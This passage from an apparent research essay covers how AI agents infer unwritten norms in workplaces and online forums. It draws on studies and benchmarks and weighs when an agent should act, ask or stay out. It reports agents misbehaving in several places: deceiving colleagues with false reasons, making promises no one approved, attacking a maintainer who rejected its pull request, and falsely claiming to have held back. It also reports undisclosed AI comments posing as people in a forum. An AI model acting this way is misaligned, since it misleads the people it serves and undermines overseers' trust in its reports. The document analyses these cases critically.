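An agent usually has to join a team before it can collect any evidence about the team's unwritten rules. Anyone can read the reverts on a Wikipedia article and most of the arguments behind them, but a team's corrections and arguments happen in private messages, meetings and edits to internal documents, which outsiders can't see and colleagues in other teams often can't either.

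The rules also depend on rank and role. The agent in Qadri and colleagues' study tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs. Tagging an engineer might have been right, but the vice president didn't handle individual bugs. The agent also treated old drafts as current. It left so many comments about "contradictions" between document versions that developers lost part of a morning to them.

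Penalties at work are often late, private or hard to recognise. One participant complained that the agent had turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. Nobody reverted them either, so the agent got no feedback to learn from. A colleague who objects may tell only the agent's administrator or a friend.

Some agents act on behalf of a named person. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company in which agents post from employees' own accounts on Slack, a workplace chat service. Of 180 agents negotiating over who would do which task, 31 offered a colleague a favour that no employee had approved, such as reviewing their work. The employee whose account was used would then have to keep the promise or explain why not.

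### How people learn the norms of a new job

Researchers call the process of learning an organisation's ways organisational socialisation. Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, which came out in its final form in 1979, distinguish six ways in which organisations can vary it:

| Choice | What varies |
|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Whether newcomers learn as a group or alone |
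| Formal or informal | Whether they train separately or learn on the job |
| Sequential or random | Whether the steps come in a set order |
| Fixed or variable | Whether there is a known timetable |
| Serial or disjunctive | Whether an experienced member in a similar role guides them |
| Investiture or divestiture | Whether the organisation accepts who they already are or tries to change it |

Van Maanen and Schein argued that the way people learn a role affects what they do with it. For example, they expected a newcomer with an experienced guide to accept the role as it was, and one without a guide to change it. Moring's review of this research, *Newcomer information seeking*, cites the objection that choices such as whether to provide a guide describe what an organisation does but don't determine how a person responds.

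There is some evidence that how employers introduce newcomers to a job matters. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business graduates after four and ten months in new jobs. Graduates who had a more structured introduction were less unsure of their role and tried to change it less, but those who had a more individual one rated their own performance higher. An agent that someone simply adds to a team chat gets almost no structure, since it learns alone and on the job, often with no earlier agent to copy. If the results for people carry over, a team that wants an agent to follow its conventions should assign someone to show it how things work.

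Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs about how they sought out information. They learned technical matters mainly by asking, and everything else mainly by watching. They went mostly to supervisors for technical information, the demands of the role and feedback on their performance, but mostly to peers for norms and social information. These patterns stayed the same over the six months. The study covers one profession and relies on self-reports.

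An agent usually gets its instructions from a manager or administrator. A manager can describe the job but may not know that the engineers expect a warning before a change. The accountants picked up norms from the people working beside them, so this agent would be learning from the wrong people.

According to Moring's review, newcomers who learn by watching need access to people who do the same work, and may misread what they see if they can't discuss it afterwards. An agent that reads only the chat will miss whatever the team settled in a meeting. Human newcomers tend to borrow from several role models instead of copying one. Doing the same should help an agent avoid mistaking one colleague's habits for the team's norms.

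An agent that copies a good human colleague can still go wrong, because people may expect different things from an agent. A participant in a study by Qadri and colleagues said that people would take time to explain something to a junior colleague, but when an agent needed the same help, they asked why it wasn't adding value. Human newcomers can also look incompetent when they ask questions, which is partly why they prefer to watch.

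### Contextual integrity

Many workplace norms concern who may tell what to whom. An agent can state these norms using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person it is about), type, and the condition under which the sender shares it. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, so sharing the same fact can be acceptable in one conversation and a breach in another.

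Suppose a client asks why Priya missed a call, and her manager tells an agent to send a short explanation. The agent finds a message from Priya telling the manager that she was having surgery and expected to return on 14 March.

| Part of the flow | Priya's message | The agent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Priya | The agent, writing for the manager |
| Recipient | Her manager | The client |
| Subject | Priya | Priya |
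| Type | Surgery and return date | Still to decide |
| Condition | In confidence, so that the manager can arrange cover | Priya has agreed to nothing further |

The client needs to know whom to contact and for how long. The agent could write, "Priya is away until 14 March, and Tomas is looking after your project until then." Mentioning the surgery would break the condition under which Priya shared it, even though it would truthfully answer the client's question. If Priya had written that she was happy for clients to know, the agent could mention it.

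The agent still has to infer part of the norm. Some teams give clients a return date, while others say only that a colleague is unavailable. The agent could look at what the team told clients about earlier absences. If it found six messages that all gave a date and a replacement but no reason, it would have good grounds for the reply above.

The agent also has to consider what the client could work out. "Priya will be back when her doctor agrees" doesn't mention surgery, but it reveals a health problem. Taraz and colleagues saw this mistake repeatedly. In one case, agents were supposed to hide an employee's wish to avoid a colleague called Bob. They checked their drafts for his name, but then posted that "the pairing on that ticket" was the obstacle, even though everyone in the channel, including Bob, knew who was on the ticket.

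Checking only for relevance is a poor substitute for this analysis. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, describes one system that defines private information as anything irrelevant to the task. Priya's surgery is relevant to explaining her absence, so such a system might disclose it.

An agent also can't assume that a file is ready to share just because the team has permission to open it. A participant in Qadri and colleagues' study kept an unfinished poster in a shared team folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted a link to the poster. The team could already open it, but the participant hadn't yet chosen to show it to them.

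### Tests that hand the agent a written policy

In some workplace tests, the agent is given the rules. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has an agent handle customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company and gives it a policy written in ordinary language. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require the agent to refuse the customer. Others require it to change the company's records, and it passes only if the database ends up in the right state and the conversation meets the stated requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on the telecoms tasks, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

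Real companies usually spread their rules over many documents. For *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 698 documents for a fictional bank, and 97 tasks that each require about 19 of those documents on average. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it because of the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions.

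The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents each task needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so the agents had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them. Newer models do better, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a top score of 51.3% on the banking test. An agent with access to a company's complete handbook may still break the rules in it.

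### Tests that leave the expectation unstated

Having to infer a rule makes the task harder still. In NormGym, the simulated world described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a breach in 90.7% of trials when Li and colleagues told it the norm and in 44.0% when it had to infer the norm. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with the norms of a real team.

There is much less evidence about workplaces than about forums or code. Forum researchers could study millions of moderation decisions, and code researchers had public repositories with full histories. Companies seldom publish their messages, so most researchers invent a company and decide its norms themselves. Qadri and colleagues studied real teams, but they collected accounts of what went wrong and didn't measure how often the agent broke a norm.

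*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on contextual integrity. In each of its 125 tasks, an agent had to pass information to someone, such as a superior, a peer or an outside partner. The agent had to work out by itself which four pieces of information the recipient needed and which four would breach a privacy norm if shared.

| Model | Needed information passed on | Tasks with at least one privacy breach |
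|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 27.8% |
| Grok-3 | 95.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.1% | 15.8% |

These are the models that leaked the most and the least of the nine, plus the newest from OpenAI. DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least largely because it left out so much information of every kind. Models leaked more when reporting to a superior than when writing to staff, and they generally leaked least to people outside the company. An agent with this pattern might keep Priya's surgery from the client but mention it to a senior manager who had no need to know.

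All nine models are now old, so current ones may do better. The test also provides little evidence about whether models can learn a particular team's rules. A language model decided what counted as sensitive, and human annotators agreed with its labels 82.5–95% of the time, so the labels reflect what most people would expect in any office.

Taraz and colleagues tested whether agents could infer a person's wish from private messages and reconcile it with other norms. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had to take different tasks, one of which involved working with Bob. Each had confided to friends in private messages that she avoided Bob because of repeated harassment. Their agents received only a broad request to handle the planning, but could read those messages. Another agent kept asking for concrete reasons.

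The agents inferred the wish easily, and 135 of the 140, running on seven openly available models, tried to keep their employee away from Bob. But 107 of them gave a false or misleading reason, such as claiming that Alice was well prepared for the other task when she had told a colleague that she wasn't. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

The researchers also varied how firmly the agents' instructions protected confidences:

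| Instruction on confidentiality | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Revealed that the employee was unprepared | Pursued the wish without deceiving anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 25% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 12% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 16% | 21% |

A written rule almost eliminated the disclosure it targeted. It had much less effect on a second confidence from the same private conversation, because agents treated an employee's lack of preparation as ordinary work information. With the rule in place, more of the agents that kept the secret misled their colleagues, and also telling agents never to lie for Alice didn't reduce this. The experiment covers one unusually difficult scenario, in which no choice satisfied every norm, so the percentages are weak evidence about routine work. It does suggest that before speaking for someone, an agent should check whether the norms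 it has inferred conflict.

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) tests agents on routine work in a simulation of six months at a company. The agents search an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files for tasks that the employee owes somebody, then carry them out. Across 120 tasks, 17 models scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1. Of 1,663 tasks that the agents wrongly took on, 60% were requests that somebody had already answered and 28% belonged to a colleague. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, took on about 71 requests per run that belonged to colleagues, while three of the five strongest models took on none.

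On tasks that involved documents and messages, agents chose the wrong audience, channel or document in 20.7% of attempts. One agent listed some failed jobs correctly but posted the list in chat after a colleague had asked for an email. Chen and colleagues made sure that each request stated what its correct outcome depended on, including the recipients, so the scores measure how well agents notice stated expectations rather than local etiquette they had to infer. The scores would probably be lower if the agents had to infer the channel from past messages.

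Other tests hide a requirement and check whether the agent meets it. In *π-Bench* (2026), agents could have recovered many hidden requirements from earlier sessions with the same user, but some treated each message as a separate request. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment but may still expect calls from emergency contacts to get through. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents complied less well when constraints were unclear, and rarely asked about them.

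These requirements mostly belong to one user. *SCENE* (2026) comes closer to a team by placing an agent in a simulated group chat whose members follow a hidden norm. It gives the example of friends who respond to bad news with jokes, so that open sympathy seems awkward. The agent has to learn the norm from what members do and how they react to its mistakes. The test scores whether the agent infers the norm, notices a sanction and changes its behaviour.

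### Learning from edits and corrections

An agent that drafts emails or reports can learn from the edits people make before sending them. Its tone is likely to need correcting, especially on a team that writes short, blunt messages. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared more than 600 emails that people and language models wrote for a game about human resources. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied more.

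*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that compares its draft with the user's version and writes a short summary of what changed and in what circumstances. In one example, the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first writing to someone called Jack about available dates. Recording the circumstances matters because the user might prefer "Best regards" in a letter to a client.

A missing correction is weak evidence of approval, as it is on forums. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates two users, one who corrects a draft for every preference and one who corrects it for only some of them each time. If a colleague has four preferences and enforces two at random on each draft, a draft that breaks one of them has an even chance of going uncorrected. The same mistake has a 1 in 8 chance of going uncorrected in three drafts in a row, so an agent should see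 a phrase left unchanged in several drafts before concluding that it is acceptable.

Both systems learn an individual's preferences. To infer a team norm, an agent would have to check whether several colleagues independently make the same change, including to each other's writing. It could also ask the team to confirm the result. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that when a person keeps changing an agent's code in the same way, the agent should draft a general rule for the team to approve. This would extend code review conventions that the team had never written down. It could also work for reports and emails, but nobody appears to have tested it in an office.

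Rebukes are harder to interpret than edits. In Qadri and colleagues' study, an engineering lead told the agent to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel. The agent replied privately that it would prefer to receive such feedback in private. To learn from the rebuke, it would have had to work out whether it had posted too often, on the wrong subject, or in a channel where people wanted it only to answer questions.

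### What an agent may read, and what reading costs

The law on reading employees' messages differs between countries, and technical access to a mailbox doesn't make reading it lawful. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a legal basis for processing personal data, to tell employees about it, and to use no more data than the purpose requires. Consent is often a weak basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. An employer would struggle to justify having an agent read everyone's mail just to learn the team's manners. The employer has to settle what the agent may lawfully read before it starts, and the agent should treat its permissions as an outer limit.

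In Qadri and colleagues' study, every team member signed an agreement before the agent joined. An administrator chose which folders it could read by default, and anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to keep the agent from reading it. The agent could start private conversations only with people who had agreed to them, and it kept what they said there out of its group discussions.

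That last restriction also made the agent less useful. One participant pointed out that a good project manager uses what people say in private to handle a group discussion better, without repeating it. An agent that can't use information from one conversation in another won't learn, for instance, that a colleague dislikes public praise. But participants also worried about an agent without this restriction. One feared that it would repeat something from a 20-person channel in a channel of 1,500.

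An agent that reads more has more information it could leak. If it has a 5% chance of disclosing each sensitive item, independently of the others, it will disclose at least one of four items 19% of the time and at least one of 20 items 64% of the time. Fu and colleagues found that privacy breaches grew worse as the amount of information in a task increased. The risk may also grow over months as an agent remembers more, but there is little evidence about this. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found no existing privacy benchmark that followed one agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment.

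Close reading can also make the evidence less representative. Some participants in Qadri and colleagues' study moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places the agent couldn't see. If team members do this often, the agent will learn the team's norms only from what they are willing to say in front of it.

An agent can learn a good deal without private messages. It could begin with the team's written guidance, the channels that members have invited it to read, and corrections to its own work. When it infers a rule, it should record the rule and a pointer to the evidence instead of copying the messages, so that people who can't open the messages don't learn their contents from the agent's notes. Some rules reveal too much even without the messages. In the simulated company, the note "don't put Alice and Bob on the same task" would have given away Alice's secret to anyone who read it.

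## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay out

An agent that has inferred a community's rules will still be unsure of some of them. It can act anyway, ask someone, or stay out. It should first find out whether the community allows AI participants, since a post that follows every other rule may be unwelcome because an AI wrote it.

### Whether the community admits AI

A community's rules about AI may restrict AI as a topic, text or images that a model produced, or accounts that act without a person in charge. An agent has to look for all three. In April 2026, for example, the moderators of r/programming announced a trial ban on all content about large language models, according to Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content*. That ban covered the topic, whoever wrote the post. AIhub's *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (2025)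 suggests that rules about AI are most likely in large forums and in those about art or celebrities, though its data end in 2024.

The r/opensource ban of 24 October 2026 shows how unclear such a rule can be. A moderator barred any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". According to Zorz, the moderator also used the announcement to require that projects be at least a year old and have "subjectively 3+" contributors. The moderator told people who don't speak English to find another community, because the moderators couldn't distinguish AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. When somebody asked how the moderators would separate AI-generated projects from those that only used a model to check for bugs, the moderator replied that there was no objective way.

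Two days later, after commenters had pointed out that Linus Torvalds uses AI in his work on Linux, the moderator promised adjustments and said Linux would remain welcome (Popular AI, 2026, *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*). A second moderator, who had objected to the new rules, left the team. An agent therefore can't tell exactly which projects the ban covers. But it can be fairly sure that its own posts would be unwelcome, because the moderators turned away human developers rather than risk admitting AI-written text. Asking is also risky, since anyone who requests an exception after a failed attempt to post gets a permanent ban.

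Software projects are more welcoming, at least to people who use AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly by searching 2,000 popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI use and 14.9% forbid it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) found that 51% of 118 policies require contributors to disclose AI use and 74% require human involvement.

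Projects that say "AI is welcome" usually mean that a person may use it. Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects, offers three model policies, ranging from welcoming AI-assisted work to discouraging it. All three exclude fully autonomous agents, which an agent could easily miss if it only searched a policy for the word "welcome". Most projects have no policy. Hora found only 118 policies in 1,000 projects, and an agent shouldn't read the other projects' silence as permission.

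Communities even differ on how to disclose the use of AI. By convention, Linux kernel contributors add a line to the commit naming the AI tool and model. Contributors to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, are forbidden to add such lines and are expected to disclose AI use in the pull request description instead. An agent that followed the Linux convention in Kubernetes would therefore break a rule, even though it was trying to be honest about using AI.

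The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how, in February 2026, an apparently autonomous agent submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, for an issue labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained that nothing was wrong with the code. That may be true, but the agent had judged its work by whether it ran, and Scientific Python explains that projects reserve such issues for teaching new contributors. A maintainer who only wanted the code could have had an AI write it.

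### The r/changemyview experiment

Members of r/changemyview post opinions and invite others to argue against them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to people. The forum had a rule against AI-generated comments, and the researchers did not tell the members or moderators what they were doing.

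Their preliminary paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of AI comment. "Generic" comments came from models given only the post. "Personalized" comments came from models also given the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. "Community aligned" comments came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas, to learn the forum's style and implicit norms. Personalized comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for members' comments.

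The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. But the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes a prompt prepared for the study that prohibited lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona". He points out that this undermines the comparison with human members, since inventing a relevant life story may be persuasive whether a person or a model does it.

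The moderators complained to the university that the researchers had manipulated members without consent. They also argued that the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. They said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but initially declined to oppose publication because it considered the risks minimal. The researchers later apologised and abandoned both publication and the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

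The researchers' defence has some merit, because a persuasion experiment can't tell each participant which comments are artificial. But it doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators, who could have kept the details private or proposed a study with volunteers. The moderators might well have refused, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask. An agent could repeat this mistake by deciding that its task is valuable enough to justify breaking a rule, when the task benefits its operator and harms the forum.

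### Fitting in without disclosure

One objection to teaching agents local norms at all is that the same skill helps an undisclosed agent pass as a member, and the experiment supports this objection. The Zurich accounts earned more than 10,000 points from other members' votes, and according to the paper, nobody raised a concern that AI had written their comments. Some members may have had suspicions they didn't voice, but the accounts evidently fitted in well enough to keep posting for four months.

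The risk raised in the objection is real, but the experiment doesn't show that learning local norms caused it. The generic comments also went unnoticed, though the models that wrote them had no training in the forum's norms. Such training might matter more in a forum with stranger customs, where an agent's first post would otherwise show that it was an outsider.

A community or platform can also require agents to disclose that they are AI. Disclosure lets members decide how to treat an agent, but the agent still needs to learn norms such as which tag to use, how long a post should be and which subjects are off limits. Someone running a covert influence campaign will ignore the requirement, so platforms also need ways to detect undisclosed agents.

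Developers should build agents to disclose that they are AI, rather than leave them to infer whether to do so from members' behavior. People in a forum don't announce that they are human, so an agent that copied them wouldn't disclose what it is. It might also copy their personal anecdotes and claim experiences it never had. Disclosure doesn't give an agent permission to take part, and Wikipedia editors blocked TomWikiAssist after it had said what it was.

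### When to act without asking

Suppose the community does admit agents, but this one isn't sure whether a particular post would break a rule. Let p be the probability of a breach, B the cost of a breach and Q the cost of asking. If asking reliably reveals the answer, the agent should act without asking only if:

p × B < Q, or equivalently p < Q/B

If a breach does 20 times as much harm as a question, the agent should ask when the chance of a breach is above 1/20, or 5%. At a 3% chance, the expected harm from acting is 0.6 times the harm from asking, so the agent should act. At 10%, it is twice the harm from asking, so the agent should ask.

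Staying out is better than asking if the contribution is worth too little. Let V be its value to the community when the rules allow it. The expected values are:

- acting: (1 − p)V − pB
- asking first: (1 − p)V − Q
- staying out: 0

If V is three times the burden of a question, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 3 is more than 1, so when p is below 67%. The agent should act if p is below 5%, ask if it is between 5% and 67%, and stay out if it is higher. If nobody will answer, the agent should act only when p is below V/(V + B), or 13%. If the contribution is worth less than the burden of a question, as with many typo corrections, the agent should never ask. It should make the correction if it is almost certain that this is allowed, and otherwise leave the typo alone.

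The calculation has to include harm to other people, and p has to be the probability of a breach rather than of a penalty. In the earlier example of self-promotion, an agent that had seen twenty such posts stay up was still 59% confident that the forum banned them. If moderators remove only 5% of breaches, the agent's own post would have about a 3% chance of removal. If the agent compared that 3% with the 5% threshold, it would post even though it thought it was probably breaking a rule.

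Irreversible actions need a much lower threshold. With some invented costs:

| Possible breach | Cost, measured in questions | Act without asking if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| An edit that anyone can undo in a moment | 4 | 25% |
| A post that a moderator has to find and remove | 20 | 5% |
| A confidential message to the wrong client | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The threshold for asking falls when many agents could make the same mistake and share one answer. Suppose breaking a rule does as much harm as asking 20 questions, so an agent acting alone should ask only if the chance of breaking one is above 5%. If 1,000 copies of the agent read one forum's rules and each concludes that a certain post has a 4% chance of breaking them, any one copy alone would be right to post. But if all of them post, the expected harm equals that of 0.04 × 1,000 × 20, or 800, questions. Because the copies would all be wrong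 for the same reason, a single question could prevent this harm if they shared the answer, and the threshold for the group falls to 1/20,000, or 0.005%. If the copies were in 1,000 forums with unrelated rules, they would need 1,000 questions to prevent the same expected harm, and the threshold would still be 5%.

An overconfident agent should lower its threshold for asking too. If breaches happen four times as often as it predicts, an action it rates at 3% has a 12% chance of being a breach, and the expected harm is 2.4 times that of asking a question. The agent should therefore ask whenever its own estimate is above 1.25%. It can work out the correction from its record of past predictions. In a new community it has no such record and should assume it is overconfident.

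### Searching before asking

The agent may be able to find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records, ask a person or continue with other work. Let r be the probability that the answer is in the records and a the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

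r × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − a)^k)

If r is 60% and a is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the chance falls to 21%, 14% and 8%. If a search takes a tenth as much effort as a question and delay doesn't matter, another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 10%, so the agent should ask after three failed searches.

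An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. When several agents share one person's attention, they should coordinate. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' proposed policy for doing so cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

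The model is about a person who delegated the tasks and wants them done. A volunteer moderator has no such interest in an agent's task, so an interruption that a manager would accept may be unreasonable in a forum. The model also assumes that every answer is correct, but the r/opensource moderators disagreed with each other about their own rules.

### What each alternative costs the community

Between acting and staying out, an agent has several options, most of which use somebody else's time:

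| Option | What the agent may learn | What it costs the community |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for longer | Rules that other people break or discuss | Nothing, except that a useful contribution arrives later |
| Ask a moderator or maintainer | The answer to a specific question | An interruption and the time to reply |
| Submit a draft | Whether this piece of work is acceptable | A review, which may take longer than the work did |
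| Make a small, reversible contribution | Whether anyone objects | Somebody has to notice a mistake and undo it |
| State what it is unsure about | Possibly a correction | A little reading |

Watching has the fewest drawbacks and should usually come first, though an agent could watch indefinitely without seeing anyone break the rule in question. Wynn and colleagues set in advance how often the newcomer to their debate community would watch instead of taking part. They leave building an agent that decides this itself to future work.

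Even short questions add up for moderators. The r/opensource moderators estimated that they received 20 requests for exceptions a day, which would take an hour of unpaid work at three minutes each. An agent should therefore ask only after searching, and only about its specific case. "May I link to my operator's free guide in reply to this question?" is much easier to answer than "What are your rules on promotion?"

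A draft can take more of reviewers' time than any other option, even though it looks more polite than a finished contribution. According to Scientific Python, reviewing an AI-generated pull request can take far longer than writing it did. Its middle policy therefore accepts AI-assisted work only if a maintainer has already agreed to the proposed change. Homebrew, which distributes software for Mac and Linux, limits each contributor to one open AI-assisted pull request, so one person can't fill the queue even if every request needs a full review.

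A small contribution limits the damage if the agent is wrong, but if it isn't removed, that may only mean that nobody looked at it. An action that can be undone may also still not be permitted, as with the unapproved edits in Wikipedia's sandboxes.

An agent's doubts are most useful when they are specific enough for somebody to act on. A maintainer who reads "I couldn't find a rule on changelog entries for documentation fixes, so I haven't added one" knows what to check, whereas a maintainer who reads a general warning that the work may contain mistakes has to find them.

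### How well agents judge when to ask

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often act when they should stop. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. The tasks in each pair were almost identical, but in one the agent had a reason to refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passed a pair only if it held back in that task and acted in the other, so always acting or always refusing would score zero.

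| Model | Acted correctly | Held back correctly | Passed both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs on average, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28%. The second result is discouraging for inferring local norms, since a forum's posted rules and its members' behavior often conflict.

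The agents also weren't detectably more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that called for such an action and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. The calculation above recommends lowering the threshold for irreversible actions, but agents therefore don't seem to do this by themselves.

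When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent that reason. In 2.6% of all runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed that it had held back. Such a claim is especially harmful in a community, because moderators who believe it won't look for anything to undo.

These tasks concern faulty or risky requests, not a group's customs, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at holding back, so greater ability alone may not teach agents when to hold back.

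Agents can also ask too much. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments when the user's preferences were unclear. An agent should act if one choice is acceptable under every possible preference, and ask if each preference could be satisfied but no single choice satisfies them all. The models could recognise when they needed clarification, but they still intervened when an acceptable choice was available.

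The same test would save moderators many questions. If an agent can't tell whether a forum requires a tag or just allows it, it can add the tag and comply either way. It needs to ask only if the possible rules call for different actions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. A person has many facts that the agent lacks, and the agent has to find the few that would change its decision.

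### Norms an agent should not follow

An agent can know that a group enforces a norm without endorsing it. Wynn and colleagues point out that enforcement can sustain almost any arbitrary rule, so it is no evidence that the rule is good. An agent has to know a bad norm to predict how people will react, but it doesn't have to follow it.

Some conflicts between a local norm and a wider rule are easy to settle in principle. If a sales team routinely passes around customers' medical details, the agent should obey privacy law instead of the team. The team's norm, like that of subreddits that tolerate abuse, permits something a wider rule forbids, and the agent can comply with the rule by not joining in.

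An operator's instructions are harder to handle, because the operator has the right to direct the agent but not to change another community's rules. Suppose a company tells its agent to recommend a product in a forum that bans promotion, or to submit a patch to a project that excludes autonomous agents. The agent should tell the company about the rule instead of breaking it. It could suggest buying an advertisement, or give the patch to an employee who can review it and submit it under the project's policy. The agent should also report the conflict if it is told to hide that it is an AI in a forum that requires disclosure, and it should not comply.

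Norms can also treat members unfairly. The r/opensource language rule excludes developers who need translation, while all three of Scientific Python's model policies allow AI for translation and grammar. If a developer asks an agent to translate a post for r/opensource, the agent should explain the rule and not disguise the translation, even if it considers the rule unjust, because the rule restricts what it may do in somebody else's forum. But the agent shouldn't learn from the rule to ignore or report people whose English is imperfect, because it would then be taking part in the unfair treatment.

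Disagreeing with a restriction seldom justifies breaking it in secret. The Zurich researchers and the matplotlib agent both thought a rule stood in the way of something worthwhile, and each could have argued for an exception or gone elsewhere. Staying out can also do harm. If an agent at a factory finds a safety fault and learns that its colleagues never report faults to managers, keeping quiet would follow the local norm but could get someone hurt. The agent should report the fault to whoever is responsible for safety and tell its operator that it has done so.

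## Measuring whether an agent can learn local rules

An agent can choose sensibly between acting, asking and staying out only if it has inferred the local rules correctly, and a single compliance score doesn't show whether it has. Suppose an agent pushes in front of other customers at a café. It may not know that people queue, or it may know but not have noticed the queue. If this café's queue bends in an unusual way, the agent may have failed to work that out, or worked it out and lost track of it while ordering. These failures need different remedies, so a test should measure four abilities separately:

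| Ability | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a familiar norm | Asks about it directly | "Should a customer join the back of the queue?" |
| Following a stated rule | States the rule and sets a task | "Queue to the left of the counter, then order" |
| Inferring an unknown rule | Shows what members do and what they sanction, then asks for the rule | "How do people queue here?" |
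| Acting on an inferred rule while finishing a task | Shows the same evidence and sets the task without stating the rule | "Order a coffee" |

### Familiar norms

Older benchmarks mostly measure the first ability. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) collects rules of thumb about everyday situations, such as wanting to call the police on the neighbours, and tests whether models can reason about new situations. *NormBank* (2023) adds details of the setting, because the same behaviour can be fine in one place and rude in another. A model that does well on these tests knows what many people consider acceptable, but its score is little evidence of whether it could learn how people queue at a particular café.

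An agent may also know a norm without using it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes. Each scene contained visible evidence that a familiar norm applied, but the instructions didn't mention the norm. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They never followed two common norms, washing the dishes they had used and returning shared objects.

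A hint about the general type of norm, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. Even then, the models both followed the rule and reached the goal in only 50.6% of trials. As the hints became more explicit, fewer failures came from overlooking the norm, and more came from breaking the norm to reach the goal or giving up the goal to follow the norm.

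Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro five entries from *NormBank*, which raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant people and objects that mentioned no norms raised compliance to 67.1%. The model had apparently already learned the norms but needed help detecting when one applied. The comparison is a little unfair to *NormBank*, because people wrote the descriptions to include exactly what mattered, while nobody checked whether the retrieved entries were relevant.

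*LoSoNA* (2026) tests unfamiliar norms instead. As in *SCENE*, the agent joins a group chat whose members follow a hidden norm, but *LoSoNA* scores only one reply. If that reply breaks the norm, the tester can't tell whether the agent missed the norm or noticed it but failed to apply it.

### How NormGym works

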